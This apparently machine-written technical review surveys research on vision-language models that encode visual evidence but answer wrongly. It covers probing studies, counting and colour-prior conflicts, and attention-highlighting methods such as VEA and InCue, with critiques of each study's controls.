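To find information that a model holds but does not report, researchers compare what they can decode inside the model with what it answers. Some also change the decoded information to see whether the answer changes.

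### What the image encoder already contains

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used tasks that need no knowledge beyond the image. In one, the first image has a dot on part of an object, such as an animal's left leg, and the second has four lettered dots. The model must give the letter of the dot on the matching part. The researchers also solved this task without the language model, by picking the lettered dot whose encoder vector was most similar to that of the dot in the first image.

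These are the accuracies for CLIP and for a VLM built on it, in percent:

| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Say which object is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Match art styles | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
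| Find the odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most tasks, the VLM did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. The same comparison of vectors still worked after the projector and in most layers of the language model, so the information was still there. Adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model usually helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. According to the project page for *Hidden in plain sight*, fine-tuning the language model also improved attention to the image the most.

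The comparison favors the encoder because the direct method receives the positions of the dots, while the VLM has to find them and read their letters. For the depth task, the researchers also trained an extra network on the encoder's output. Some of the VLM's scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four dots, and its answers leaned toward certain letters with or without the image. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the VLM handles multiple-choice questions.

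In the main experiments, only the projector was trained, so the language model had not been trained on images either. But Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar gap for the slant of textured surfaces. A linear probe on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B accounted for more than 99% of the variation in slant, from the first layer onward, yet the model could not report the slant reliably. A probe on the encoder cannot show whether the projector preserved this information.

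### How many errors had the evidence available

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often the right answer was present in the image tokens when a model answered wrongly. Their questions asked for an object's color, material or shape. In one example, the model called a red traffic light green.

The probe applies the language model's output step to the image tokens that cover the object, as if each token were about to produce a word, and this ranks the whole vocabulary. If "red" ranks above the other colors, that is evidence for red. A small classifier combines the results from all layers, and a second probe checks that the tokens also identify the object. The image comes before the question, so the wording of the question cannot have supplied the answer.

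The combined probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since the probe makes mistakes, the researchers also derived a lower bound on the true share, $\mu$. Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers in which the probe finds no evidence, and let $b$ be that share after the researchers make the object harder to see, for example by blurring it. They assume that the probe would come up empty at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when it is merely blurred. Then $p$ is at least $(1-\mu)\,b$, which gives

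$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{p}{b}$$

For example, if the probe finds nothing in 16% of the wrong answers and in 70% after blurring, the true share is at least 77%. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The assumption could fail if the probe partly relies on what is typical of an object. For example, a banana's tokens may rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow, even if the encoder lost the color. Blurring could make the banana harder to recognize and so remove this cue. Both $b$ and the bound would then be too large.

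The probe's results were probably not all guesswork, because increasing attention to the object helped more often when the probe had detected the evidence. But recognizing the color of a traffic light requires far less detail than reading a distant number, so the 84% may not apply to small text.

### Information that does not reach the answer position

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) followed information further into the model, using questions about two images. A label marks one place in the first image, and the model must choose the matching place from four in the second. The questions come in three sets that differ in difficulty. In one set the match is an exact copy of a random squiggle, in another it is the same point in a different view of a scene, and in the third it is the corresponding part of a different object.

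The encoder processes each image separately, so the language model has to compare them through attention from the second image's tokens to the first's. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly and how often a probe could decode the right option from the vector at the answer position. The last row shows the further gain from comparing the image tokens directly at the annotated places.

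| | Copied squiggles | Same scene | Corresponding parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers (%) | 41 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Probe at the answer position (%) | 64 | 80.4 | 43.3 |
| Gain from comparing image tokens (points) | 36.0 | 5.8 | 16.3 |

For corresponding parts, the image tokens contained information that the probe could not recover at the answer position. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, with gains of 25.9 and 14.3 points. This fits the explanation that the model never copies the information.

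Zhang traced the comparison in Qwen3-VL-8B to 32 heads. With squiggles, the right option's tokens attended to the marked place about ten times as much as the wrong options' tokens did. With corresponding parts, they attended to it only 1.3 times as much, so although the heads attended to the right region, their attention barely distinguished a match from a mismatch. The wrong options' tokens also attended mostly to the marked place, because it was the only one with a label.

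As a causal test, Zhang trained only the query and key computations of these heads on 2,000 questions, and accuracy at matching corresponding parts rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. The encoder did not change, so the image tokens must already have held enough information for most of the newly correct answers. Accuracy also rose on other matching datasets that were not used in training.

The choice of heads mattered less than this gain might suggest. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers gave 67.7%, and training all layers with a similar number of trainable parameters gave 79.2%. The experiment is better evidence that the information was available than that these 32 heads were all that limited the model's performance.

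Another test did distinguish these heads from random ones. Zhang copied only their attention patterns from the model trained in all layers into the untrained model, which recovered 35% to 51% of the improvement. Copying the patterns of random heads recovered at most 7%.

### Information that arrives but has no effect

With the squiggles, the model lost the information later. The probe at the answer position identified the right option 64% of the time, but the model gave it only 41% of the time. Correcting for the model's preference for certain letters narrowed this gap from 23 points to 21.

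Zhang then removed the part of the vector that the probe relied on, or doubled or quadrupled its strength. Neither change moved accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The probe had found real information about the right option, but the model did not use it to choose its answer. Strengthening the signal at that layer did not help, so a weak signal was not the only problem.

Familiar shapes gave a similar result. Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape, and it could find the letter next to a shape that the question named. If it had done one and then the other, it would have answered about 82% of the questions correctly, but it answered 63% correctly.

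The form of the information also affects how well models recall facts. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found that models recalled about half as many facts about something when they had to rely on a picture of it as when they were given its name. Apparently, a model can identify something from a picture without forming the representation it normally uses to retrieve facts.

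### Counts that models misstate

A wrong answer sometimes contains the right information. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes a response in which GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes in a picture but gave counts that added up to 188. In the case of the three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5 gave "Four" a probability of 92%, but *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports that models often switch between "Four" and "Three" when sampled repeatedly on such questions.

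El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for the right count inside two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models. They made four sets of 1,170 pictures, each with one to nine objects on a white background. Using the vector at the last text token, they trained one probe to predict the true count and another to predict the model's answer. A third predicted whether that answer would be wrong.

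All but the simplest type of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score above 80%, and did so almost perfectly in Qwen3-VL-8B. F1 combines how often a probe's predictions are right with how many of the cases it finds, and is close to accuracy when all counts are equally common.

The result comes partly from pictures that the models miscounted. InternVL2-1B was right about 26% of the time. If a probe is right for 80% of the pictures, then at least 54% of all the pictures are ones that the probe got right and the model got wrong, which is roughly seven in ten of the model's errors. The true count also became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer did.

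But a probe could recover the number of objects even if the model had not counted them. All the objects had a fixed size, so the total colored area grew with their number, and the probe could have learned to convert that area into a count.

El-Shangiti and colleagues argue that the count is present but "misaligned" with the output. To measure this, they compared the directions that the true-count probe and the output probe read. If $U_{\mathrm{gt}}$ and $U_{\mathrm{out}}$ hold the $k$ main directions of each probe, the alignment score is

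$$\mathrm{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i$$

where the $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $U_{\mathrm{gt}}^{\top} U_{\mathrm{out}}$. The score is 1 if the probes use the same directions and 0 if their directions are perpendicular. It was close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and higher, though still limited, for the linear ones.

A low score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A vector with thousands of entries can hold the same information in many places, so two probes trained to predict the same thing might also learn different directions. In some tests, Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 90% of the time, which made the two probes' training labels nearly identical.

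The researchers then tested whether the directions affect the answer, using InternVL2-1B only. If $y$ is the true count, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer and $w_c$ the direction that the probe associates with count $c$, they changed the vector $x$ to

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \, \mathrm{RMS}(x) \, \frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ is the typical size of the vector's entries and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% in the set with the clearest effect. It rose by 6 to 8 points in two others, while random directions of the same length left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

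This tests whether the direction causally affects the model's answers, but not whether the model knew the count. The researchers used each picture's true count to choose how to steer the model, so they supplied the right answer themselves. Steering toward the count that the probe reads from the model would be a fairer test of what the model knew. Even with the right answer supplied, more than half of the answers in the best set were wrong.

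In the last experiment, the researchers used the error probe to decide when to tell the model that its answer was definitely wrong and ask again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6. A second attempt can succeed without any hidden knowledge, since ruling out the first answer leaves the model one fewer number to choose from. In the case with the largest gain, asking again about every picture worked as well as using the probe.

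A model may also count the wrong things. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 real-world images for *DecoyCount*, with decoys that are easy to count by mistake. Frontier models scored below 50%, and a cue about the intended way of counting raised accuracy by 12 to 22 points. The images stayed the same, so on the questions the cue corrected, the models could extract the information they needed but did not do so without the cue.

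### When expectations compete with the image

In a picture of a blue banana, the color shown conflicts with the one a model has learned to associate with bananas. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors. At each layer, they converted the last token's vector into word scores and checked whether the color in the picture or the object's usual color scored higher. At the last layer, the color in the picture scored higher in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

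The researchers then compared the pictures on which the models answered from the image with those on which they answered from expectation. Linear probes could identify the color a tenth of the way through every model, with an AUROC above 0.86, and their confidence was almost the same for both groups. The researchers also measured how far a model's vectors moved when the banana changed from yellow to blue. This distance was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would follow the image, with an AUROC of 0.528.

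That is good evidence that the color was available to the model even when it answered wrongly. The evidence about what went wrong afterwards is weaker. Across seven models, the final gap between the two colors' scores correlated strongly with success (0.847), but success here means the color in the picture has the higher final score, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed.

Their causal test also leaves the failures unexplained. Partway through the model, they replaced the vectors for the blue banana with those for a yellow one. Between 60% and 84% of the answers changed from the color in the picture to the usual color, almost entirely because of the image tokens. The test removed correct information from the model, so it did not show what would have corrected a wrong answer.

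Pushing the vectors toward the unusual colors corrected some of the wrong answers. The best settings raised accuracy in three models by 1.4 to 3.8 points. In InternVL2, the push worked at layer 3 but did almost nothing at layer 26, where the lead usually switched from one color to the other. The researchers infer that the push must come before the model settles on an answer. A visual signal that was too weak from the start could also explain the result.

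A model's expectations do not always override what is in the picture. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of pictures to ask five models both what color the strawberry in the picture is and what color a strawberry usually is. The models mostly answered the first question correctly. They answered the second correctly for only 18% to 56% of the recolored pictures, often because they gave the color in the picture.

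Lietzow and colleagues then found a small group of heads, 2.5% to 4.8% of the total, that supported answers from general knowledge. Masking them changed 68% to 96% of these answers to the color in the picture, but it changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to the first question. These models reported the visible color by default and needed extra steps to report the usual color.

Two choices limit this conclusion. The researchers kept only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, so the experiment does not cover cases where a model calls a blue banana yellow. They also found the heads by comparing the two questions. When they instead compared two images under the same question, masking the heads found this way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the visible color. Those answers still changed less often than answers to the other question, but the difference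 was smaller.

Expectations win more often when the question is about number. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models on images that contradict what they would normally show. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the expectation instead of the image:

| Model | Whether something is present | Counting | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 | 84.5 | 14.5 |
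| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.2 | 73.7 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.1 | 85.8 | 46.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.8 | 85.0 | 33.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6 | 52.7 | 68.4 |

These models date from 2025, and the figures measure only their answers, not what they held internally. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may have detected the fifth leg but still given the usual number, or it may have failed to make out the legs and defaulted to that number. A blue banana is blue all over, so its color is much harder to miss. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) leaves the same ambiguity. It finds that many models keep their answer to a visual illusion after the picture has changed, and it lists both low resolution and the influence of familiar text as possible causes.

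### Two proposed causes of "seeing but not believing"

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly. The first is that a VLM joins a large language model to a much smaller image encoder, so patterns learned from text may override the image when the two conflict. In their example, a model linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in writing.

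Their own measurements offer only indirect support. Image tokens received less attention per token than text tokens in every layer, although the difference shrank in deeper layers. But this is how the models divide attention in general, and it doesn't show that text had more influence when they answered wrongly. The "logitech" answer could also have started with a misread word. A direct test would keep the image fixed and vary how strongly the text favors a wrong answer. In Lietzow and colleagues' color conflicts, the image often prevailed even when the question asked for general knowledge, so text does not always dominate.

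The other proposed cause is that models under-use their context. Liu and colleagues draw on studies showing that language models given retrieved documents often miss a fact in them, especially among irrelevant passages, and that emphasizing the relevant part helps. An image with a small piece of evidence and a large background may pose the same problem.

This is an analogy, and the attention measurements do not test it. A test would add irrelevant image tokens while keeping the evidence tokens unchanged. Masking the background of the original image improved Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on V*, but it is not such a test. The encoder mixes information between patches, so masking the background may also change the evidence tokens.

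### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can succeed by reading information that did not come from the image. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* with questions about where one object is relative to another, which the model could answer correctly 50% of the time by guessing. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and then ran the model again with a gray rectangle in place of each image.

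| Relation | Probe | Model with the image | Model with a gray image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

For "above or below", the probe was right 94% of the time while the model did little better than guessing, which suggests that the model had information it did not report. Strengthening the relevant direction inside the model raised its accuracy by about 20 points, to 79%. That improvement did not depend on the image's content, since the same change raised accuracy by 19 points when the image was gray.

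The model tended to answer "above", but this alone cannot explain the probe's 94%. The questions probably helped. The model still scored 70% with gray images and equal weight for the two answers, so the object names must contain some information about the answer. For example, a lamp is more often above a table than below it. Running the probe on gray images would show how much of its success came from such clues.

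The model failed differently on "in front or behind." It did worse with the image than without it, so visual information did reach its answers but shifted them toward the opposite of what the image showed.

A failed probe is also inconclusive. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained probes on averages of the encoder's vectors and warns that a score near chance shows only that these probes recovered little, not that the information was absent. Averaging can erase a detail that occupies a single patch.

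A probe can predict that an answer is wrong without detecting the right one. For example, it could learn that crowded pictures usually lead to mistakes without picking up any information about the correct count. The same limitation applies to the probes that predicted correctness in Mann and colleagues' study. A high F1 score is also easy to get when errors are common. InternVL2-1B miscounted about 74% of El-Shangiti and colleagues' pictures, so a detector that called every answer wrong would have an F1 score of 85% for finding errors.

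Zhang's experiments answer more of these objections than most studies do. When both images were gray, the probe's score fell to 31.5% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its information came from the images. Editing that information showed that the model was not using it. The same tests would be worth running on the letters that Gandikota and colleagues' model misread. If a probe could tell Q from O using the image tokens from questions the model got wrong, the encoder would have kept Q's small stroke, and the loss must have come later.

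## Emphasizing the attended region without adding detail

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so a more direct test is to make the evidence stand out and ask the question again. For example, a researcher could darken everything in the photograph except the exit sign, leaving the sign's pixels and size unchanged. If the model now gives the right number, the image it first received was probably sharp enough to read.

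This does not prove that the original image tokens contained the number. The encoder reprocesses the darkened photograph, so the tokens that cover the sign can change too. Researchers have tried both darkening the photograph and a stricter test, which keeps the encoder's output and changes only how the language model uses it.

### Darkening the rest of the image

Liu and colleagues developed a highlighting method, Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), after finding that models attend to the evidence even when they answer wrongly. It works as follows:

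1. Use the 100 annotated TextVQA questions to choose the 10% of layers whose attention best picks out the evidence. This step happens once per model.
2. For a new question, run the model just far enough to predict one token, and average the attention on each image token over the chosen layers.
3. Remove isolated bright patches from this map, then smooth it.
4. Darken the image wherever the map is low.
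5. Give the model the darkened image, with a prompt that mentions the highlighted region.

If $I_{xyc}$ is the value of color channel $c$ at pixel $(x, y)$, and $e_{xy}$ is the map's value there, from 0 to 1, the new pixel value is

$$\hat{I}_{xyc} = \left(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\, e_{xy}\right) I_{xyc}$$

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A pixel therefore keeps its full value at the brightest point of the map, 80% where the map value is 0.6, and half where it is 0. The smoothing filter is half as wide as the image's shorter side, so the image dims gradually around the attended region instead of abruptly at the edges of a word.

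### How much highlighting helps

Liu and colleagues tested VEA on eight models and the same four sets of VisualCoT questions that they had used to study attention. It raised exact match, the share of answers that match the annotated one, by an average of 5.67 points. They also tested four other methods, none of which adds pixels:

| Method | What it does | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells the model to focus on the relevant evidence | 0.1 |
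| VAR | Masks regions that get little attention in the last layer | 2.2 |
| CGR | Has the model describe the image before it answers | 3.6 |
| AGLA | Masks irrelevant regions, located with gradients, and combines the results from the masked and original images | 4.4 |
| VEA | Darkens regions that get little attention in the chosen layers | 5.7 |

CGR does not change the image, so the encoder's output is the same whether the model describes the image or answers directly. The encoder had therefore probably preserved the detail needed for the answers that CGR corrected.

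VEA's gain is harder to interpret because its prompt also changes. The new prompt includes the instruction to "only use words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region". The questions in all four sets are about text in images, so the first half of that instruction, which is missing from the prompt in the table's first row, could help without any highlight. Testing the new prompt with the original image would show how much of the gain comes from the wording.

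All 32 scores for the unmodified models equal a whole number of correct answers out of 128, but the scores for the other methods do not. The unmodified models may therefore have been tested on a different, smaller set of questions. This probably matters little, because VEA also beats the instruction-only method, whose scores do not fit the 128-question pattern, by more than 5 points on average.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Exact match fell from 73.4% to 71.0% without layer selection, to 70.9% without the removal of isolated patches, and to 68.3% without smoothing. These versions differ only in the map, so the shape of the highlight affects the answers. Making the highlight too strong also hurt performance, which the researchers attribute to lost visual context.

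### Maps borrowed from another model

For two of the four model families tested, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, the researchers made the highlights from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention because they ran out of GPU memory when extracting the models' own attention maps.

| Model | Source of the map | Without VEA (%) | With VEA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
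| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Itself | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | Itself | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | Itself | 69.3 | 75.3 |

The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, came with a map from another model, which answers almost twice as many of these questions correctly. The gain shows that LLaVA-NeXT-7B could use outside information about which region was relevant, but it doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT-7B's own attention was on that region. The same limitation applies to the tests of VEA on noisy, shrunken and partly masked images, which also used LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

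Liu and colleagues write that VEA helps smaller models most, but in exact match this pattern depends mainly on LLaVA-NeXT, which used the borrowed maps. In the two model families that used their own maps, exact match rose more for the larger model.

The gains with borrowed maps are still evidence that the image was sharp enough, because a highlight adds no pixels, wherever it comes from. But only the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 results can support the stronger claim that a model's own attention pointed to evidence the model had failed to use. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 gained an average of 5.5 points, close to the 5.8 points gained by the models with borrowed maps.

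Most errors remained even with the highlight. It reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate from 26.6% to 21.6%, a relative reduction of about a fifth. Across the four models, the relative reduction was between 11% and 21%.

### Changing attention to the same image tokens

*InCue* (November 2026) introduces a method of the same name that leaves the image unchanged. It runs the encoder on the image once, stores the resulting image tokens, $U_0$, and adds a small offset $\Delta U$ to them. It then adjusts the offset to make the text tokens attend more to the relevant region, while the model's weights stay fixed.

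To choose that region, InCue combines two maps. The first, $A$, is the attention that each image token receives from the question, the answer options and the end of the prompt, over roughly the second half of the layers. The second map shows where a small change would most affect the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy $H$ of its probabilities for the answer options. The sensitivity $S_i$ of image token $u_i$ is proportional to the size of the gradient $\partial H / \partial u_i$. The joint map is the product of the two maps, rescaled to add up to one:

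$$J_i = \frac{A_i S_i}{\sum_j A_j S_j}$$

A token with three times the average attention and four times the average sensitivity gets 12 times the weight of a token that is average on both. An attention sink with 12 times the average attention but a quarter of the average sensitivity gets only three times the weight of that average token. On V*, the joint map put 12% to 27% of its weight inside the evidence boxes, compared with less than 5% for either map alone.

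InCue then finds the window, half as wide and half as high as the image, that contains the most weight. It multiplies the weights inside this window by four and rescales the map again. The result is the target $T$. To move attention toward it, InCue lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i T_i)^2}$$

by updating the offset with step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta U \leftarrow \Delta U - \eta \, \nabla_{\Delta U}\, \mathcal{L}$$

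The loss is low when attention is high on the tokens with the most weight in the target. After each update, InCue recomputes both maps and the target, because the model's attention and uncertainty have changed. After six updates, the model gives the option with the highest score. The method uses no annotated boxes or correct answers, but it needs a list of options.

### What InCue corrects

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after InCue, which used one step size per model and six updates throughout. MME-RealWorld is a set of questions about detailed real-world scenes, and the researchers used the perception part of a smaller version.

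| Model | Image tokens | V* | HR-Bench 4K | MME-RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Up to 16,384 | 79.1 → 81.7 | 71.8 → 72.9 | 52.7 → 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Up to 2,048 | 68.6 → 72.3 | 64.0 → 64.9 | 48.6 → 50.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | Up to 3,328 | 70.7 → 77.5 | 71.3 → 70.9 | 55.1 → 57.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 256 | 51.3 → 53.4 | 51.6 → 52.3 | 42.8 → 43.1 |

*InCue* also reports a gain of 8.9 points for InternVL3-8B on V*, but that figure uses the settings that worked best on the same questions. With the fixed settings, the gain is 6.8 points.

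InCue's net gain also includes some answers that got worse. With up to 3,328 tokens, it corrected 150 of InternVL3-8B's wrong answers but made 116 right ones wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B at its full token limit, it corrected 54 and made 16 wrong. InCue is also slow. Even when it ran only on the third of the questions where the model was least certain, the average time per question rose from about 6 seconds to 52.

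Several controls suggest that the corrections come from the evidence. With 2,048 tokens, hiding the evidence tokens after the six updates lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* from 72.3% to 44.5%, while hiding the same number of tokens elsewhere changed nothing. Moving attention toward a scrambled version of the correct target left accuracy near its starting level. Training the offset only to make the model more certain changed at most two of the 191 answers.

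The offset changes both the contents of the image tokens and the attention they receive, so a simpler experiment in the same paper gives the cleanest result. The researchers left the tokens unchanged and raised the attention scores of those in the annotated region. This improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* by 2.6 to 6.3 points, depending on the token limit. For those extra correct answers, the tokens must already have contained enough information to favor the right option.

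The researchers also gave InCue the annotated box as its target, to test how much the method can help when the correct region is already known. With up to 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially got 56 of the 191 questions wrong, and steering attention to the correct box reduced that number by 12. Across the models and token limits tested, steering reduced errors by between about 11% and 34%. The reduction was smallest with 576 tokens, the coarsest input Qwen2.5-VL-7B received, as one would expect if more of the detail was already missing.

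### When more attention does not correct the answer

The researchers examined InCue's failures by tracking the margin between the right option and the strongest wrong one. They describe three kinds of failure.

In one kind of case, attention moved onto the target but the margin hardly changed. The targets were extremely small, and the researchers conclude that the image tokens had already lost the necessary detail. This happened mainly with small token limits such as 576.

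In another case, the model gave an object's usual color instead of the one in the picture, such as red for a fire hydrant or white for a tablecloth. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues traced conflicts between stored knowledge and the image to a small set of attention heads, and steered a model toward its stored knowledge by intervening on them. A general increase in attention to the object can therefore miss the heads that affect which source the model uses. As with the five-legged dog, though, the answer "red" does not by itself show that the model could make out the real color.

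The third kind begins with a confident wrong answer. The margin rose by as much as 2.09 in these cases, but the right option started too far behind for the answer to change. If an option starts 3 points behind, the odds against it are about 20 to 1. A rise of 2.09 would cut them to about 2.5 to 1, but the model would still give the same wrong answer, so a test that records only the final answer would miss the change.

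InCue's successes fit this account. In the most favorable settings, it raised InternVL3-8B's V* score by a net 17 answers. Of these, 15 came from the one-third of questions where the model's top two options had been closest.

The three kinds come from a few selected examples, and the researchers do not report how common each one is. The kinds also overlap, since a strong expectation can make a model confident in a wrong answer.

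### Diagnosing a single error

The exit sign can serve as an example of how to combine these tests. The model answered 100 although its attention was on the right part of the image. A researcher could then run three more tests:

- **Highlight:** darken everything outside the sign's annotated box, keeping the image the same size.
- **Sharper crop:** cut the sign out of the original photograph, enlarge it and add it to the input.
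- **Decoding:** train a probe on other road signs, then use it to read the number from the image tokens of the original run.

The highlight and the crop should use an annotated box. If the box is based on the model's attention, as in ViCrop, either test can fail just because the box misses the sign. Repeating both tests on a random region of the same size would show whether the answer changes for reasons unrelated to the sign.

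| Attention on the sign | Highlight corrects the answer | Crop corrects the answer | Number decodable | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The number was available, but copying or readout failed |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The encoding lost the digits |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Copying or readout failed, perhaps because of a strong expectation |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model failed to find the sign |
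| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ambiguous |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous |
| Yes | No | No | No | Ambiguous |

If only the sharper crop helps and the number cannot be decoded, the digits were probably too coarse. Ge and colleagues' control can then help show whether they were lost in the encoder, in which case an enlarged crop of the already shrunken image works as well, or in the resizing, in which case only the original pixels work.

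If a probe can decode the number but neither the highlight nor the crop helps, the researcher could blank out the digits on the sign. If the model still answers 100, it is probably relying on its expectations. If the answer changes, the digits had some influence, and the model may have misread them. None of the four tests can distinguish a failure in copying from a failure in readout. That would require a second probe at the position where the answer forms.

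When the highlight corrects the answer but the probe fails, the probe may have been too weak to read a number that was already encoded, or darkening the background may have changed the encoding and made the digits legible. Raising attention to the original tokens could help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't change the encoding. If that also corrects the answer, the weak probe is the better explanation.

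It is also hard to interpret a case where the number is decodable but only the crop corrects the answer. The tokens may encode the digits so weakly that a specially trained probe can read them but the model cannot. Researchers could reasonably call this either poor encoding or poor readout.

If every test fails, the number may be illegible even in the original photograph, which a person can check by looking at the crop. Or the model may have misunderstood the question and reported, for example, a distance instead of an exit number.

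Even the clearer patterns are only moderate evidence about a single error. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to objects, they corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found the evidence, compared with 12% of the others. If the probe found the evidence in 80% of a model's errors, these rates would put that share at 89% among the errors that extra attention corrects and 77% among the rest. A correction is therefore modest evidence that the information was there, but there is hardly any reason to conclude that it was missing when extra attention fails.

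Highlighting had an even smaller effect in their experiments. When they blurred everything around the annotated object, LLaVA-1.6's error rate fell only from 39.2% to 36.6%, although the probe had found the evidence in more than four fifths of the errors. Highlighting therefore often fails on questions about color, material and shape, even though the answer is decodable.

Recording the margin would make the test more informative when highlighting fails to correct the answer. If darkening the image around the sign makes the right exit number much more probable, and darkening around a random region does not, the sign's pixels probably contained useful information even though the model still answers 100.
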